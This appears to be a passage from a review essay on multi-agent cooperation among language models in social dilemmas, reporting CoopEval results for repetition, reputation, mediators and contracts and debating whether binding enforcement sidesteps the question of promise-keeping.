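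- **Repetition:** the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players met new partners each round and saw their recent records. In a fuller version they also saw the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediator:** players could let a mediator choose for them. It might, for example, cooperate if everyone had delegated and defect otherwise.
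- **Contract:** players could agree to payments that depended on their actions.

For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design took effect. On the scale below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average over all match-ups | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7 | 2 |
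| **Reputation, fuller record** | 23 | – |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 59 | 99 |
| **Mediator** | 70 | 100 |
| **Contract** | 80 | 100 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in these games, provided that players value the future enough where future payoffs matter. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each mechanism. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used the mechanisms. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, while almost every player accepted the winning contract. The margins of error are too wide to rank contracts above mediators with confidence, but both did clearly better than reputation.

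Scores can also be uneven when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in this setting.

The "after selection" column reports results from a simulated population in which a model's share grows if it earns more than average. Tewolde and colleagues take the resulting scores of 99 and 100 as evidence that the mechanisms withstand pressure to maximise individual payoffs. But selection only removes models that play badly, such as GPT-4o, and leaves a group whose members cooperate with each other. It does not change the models themselves. Training a model to earn more under a mechanism would be a harder test, since the model might find weaknesses in the mechanism, as the optimised deviator did in Diplomacy.

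Reputation did far worse here than in the gossip study, where written comments produced 86 per cent cooperation. Several differences could explain this. Agents in *CoopEval* saw only records of actions, while those in the gossip study read comments judging those actions. *CoopEval* also mixed models within groups, and another round was less certain to follow. In the gossip study, the instructions for the main runs explained which strategies form an equilibrium, though leaving this out made no consistent difference. A model may be unable to tell from a bare record whether a past defection was selfish or a fair punishment. Adding the records of earlier partners should help with this, but it lowered cooperation further.

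### Does enforcement assume the problem away?

The prisoner's dilemma is a problem because the players cannot bind themselves to an agreement, so adding a device that carries out agreements arguably replaces it with an easier problem. Kramár and colleagues similarly describe the assumption that agreements are binding as a key limitation of their first results. Their negotiating agents did very well with binding agreements but lost heavily to simple deviators once agreements could be broken.

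Enforcement makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Agents still have to find a good agreement and accept it, and they can always refuse. Even with enforcement available, Zhu and colleagues' comparison methods often failed to reach good agreements, as did some of the language models in *CoopEval*. Enforcement is also realistic in some settings. For example, software can hold a deposit until both sides have delivered, or submit two orders only if both parties have approved them.

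This reply works for questions about negotiation but not for questions about promise-keeping. When the environment carries out every accepted proposal, the break rate is zero by construction, so the results cannot show whether an agent would keep its word if it were free to break it. The same limit largely applies to the binding proposals in the 2018 negotiation experiment, which self-interested agents used well while ignoring nonbinding symbols.

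Enforcement also requires a commitment that a device can check. In a matrix game, the device only has to carry out C or D. In Cleanup, its designer would first have to decide what counts as keeping a promise to clean the river. The commitments in the 16-step game avoided this problem because each covered a single move forwards or backwards. Neither *CoopEval* nor the commitment games deducted anything from agents' payoffs for enforcement, although Han's set-up cost shows how quickly such a deduction can cancel the gains.

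Researchers can vary how often a referee detects and fines broken promises, while ensuring that it never fines an honest player. If the referee catches half of the broken promises, the thresholds double from 7 and 17 points to 14 and 34. Training agents with the same fine at several detection rates would show the rate at which they start to break their promises, and whether they then stop making them.
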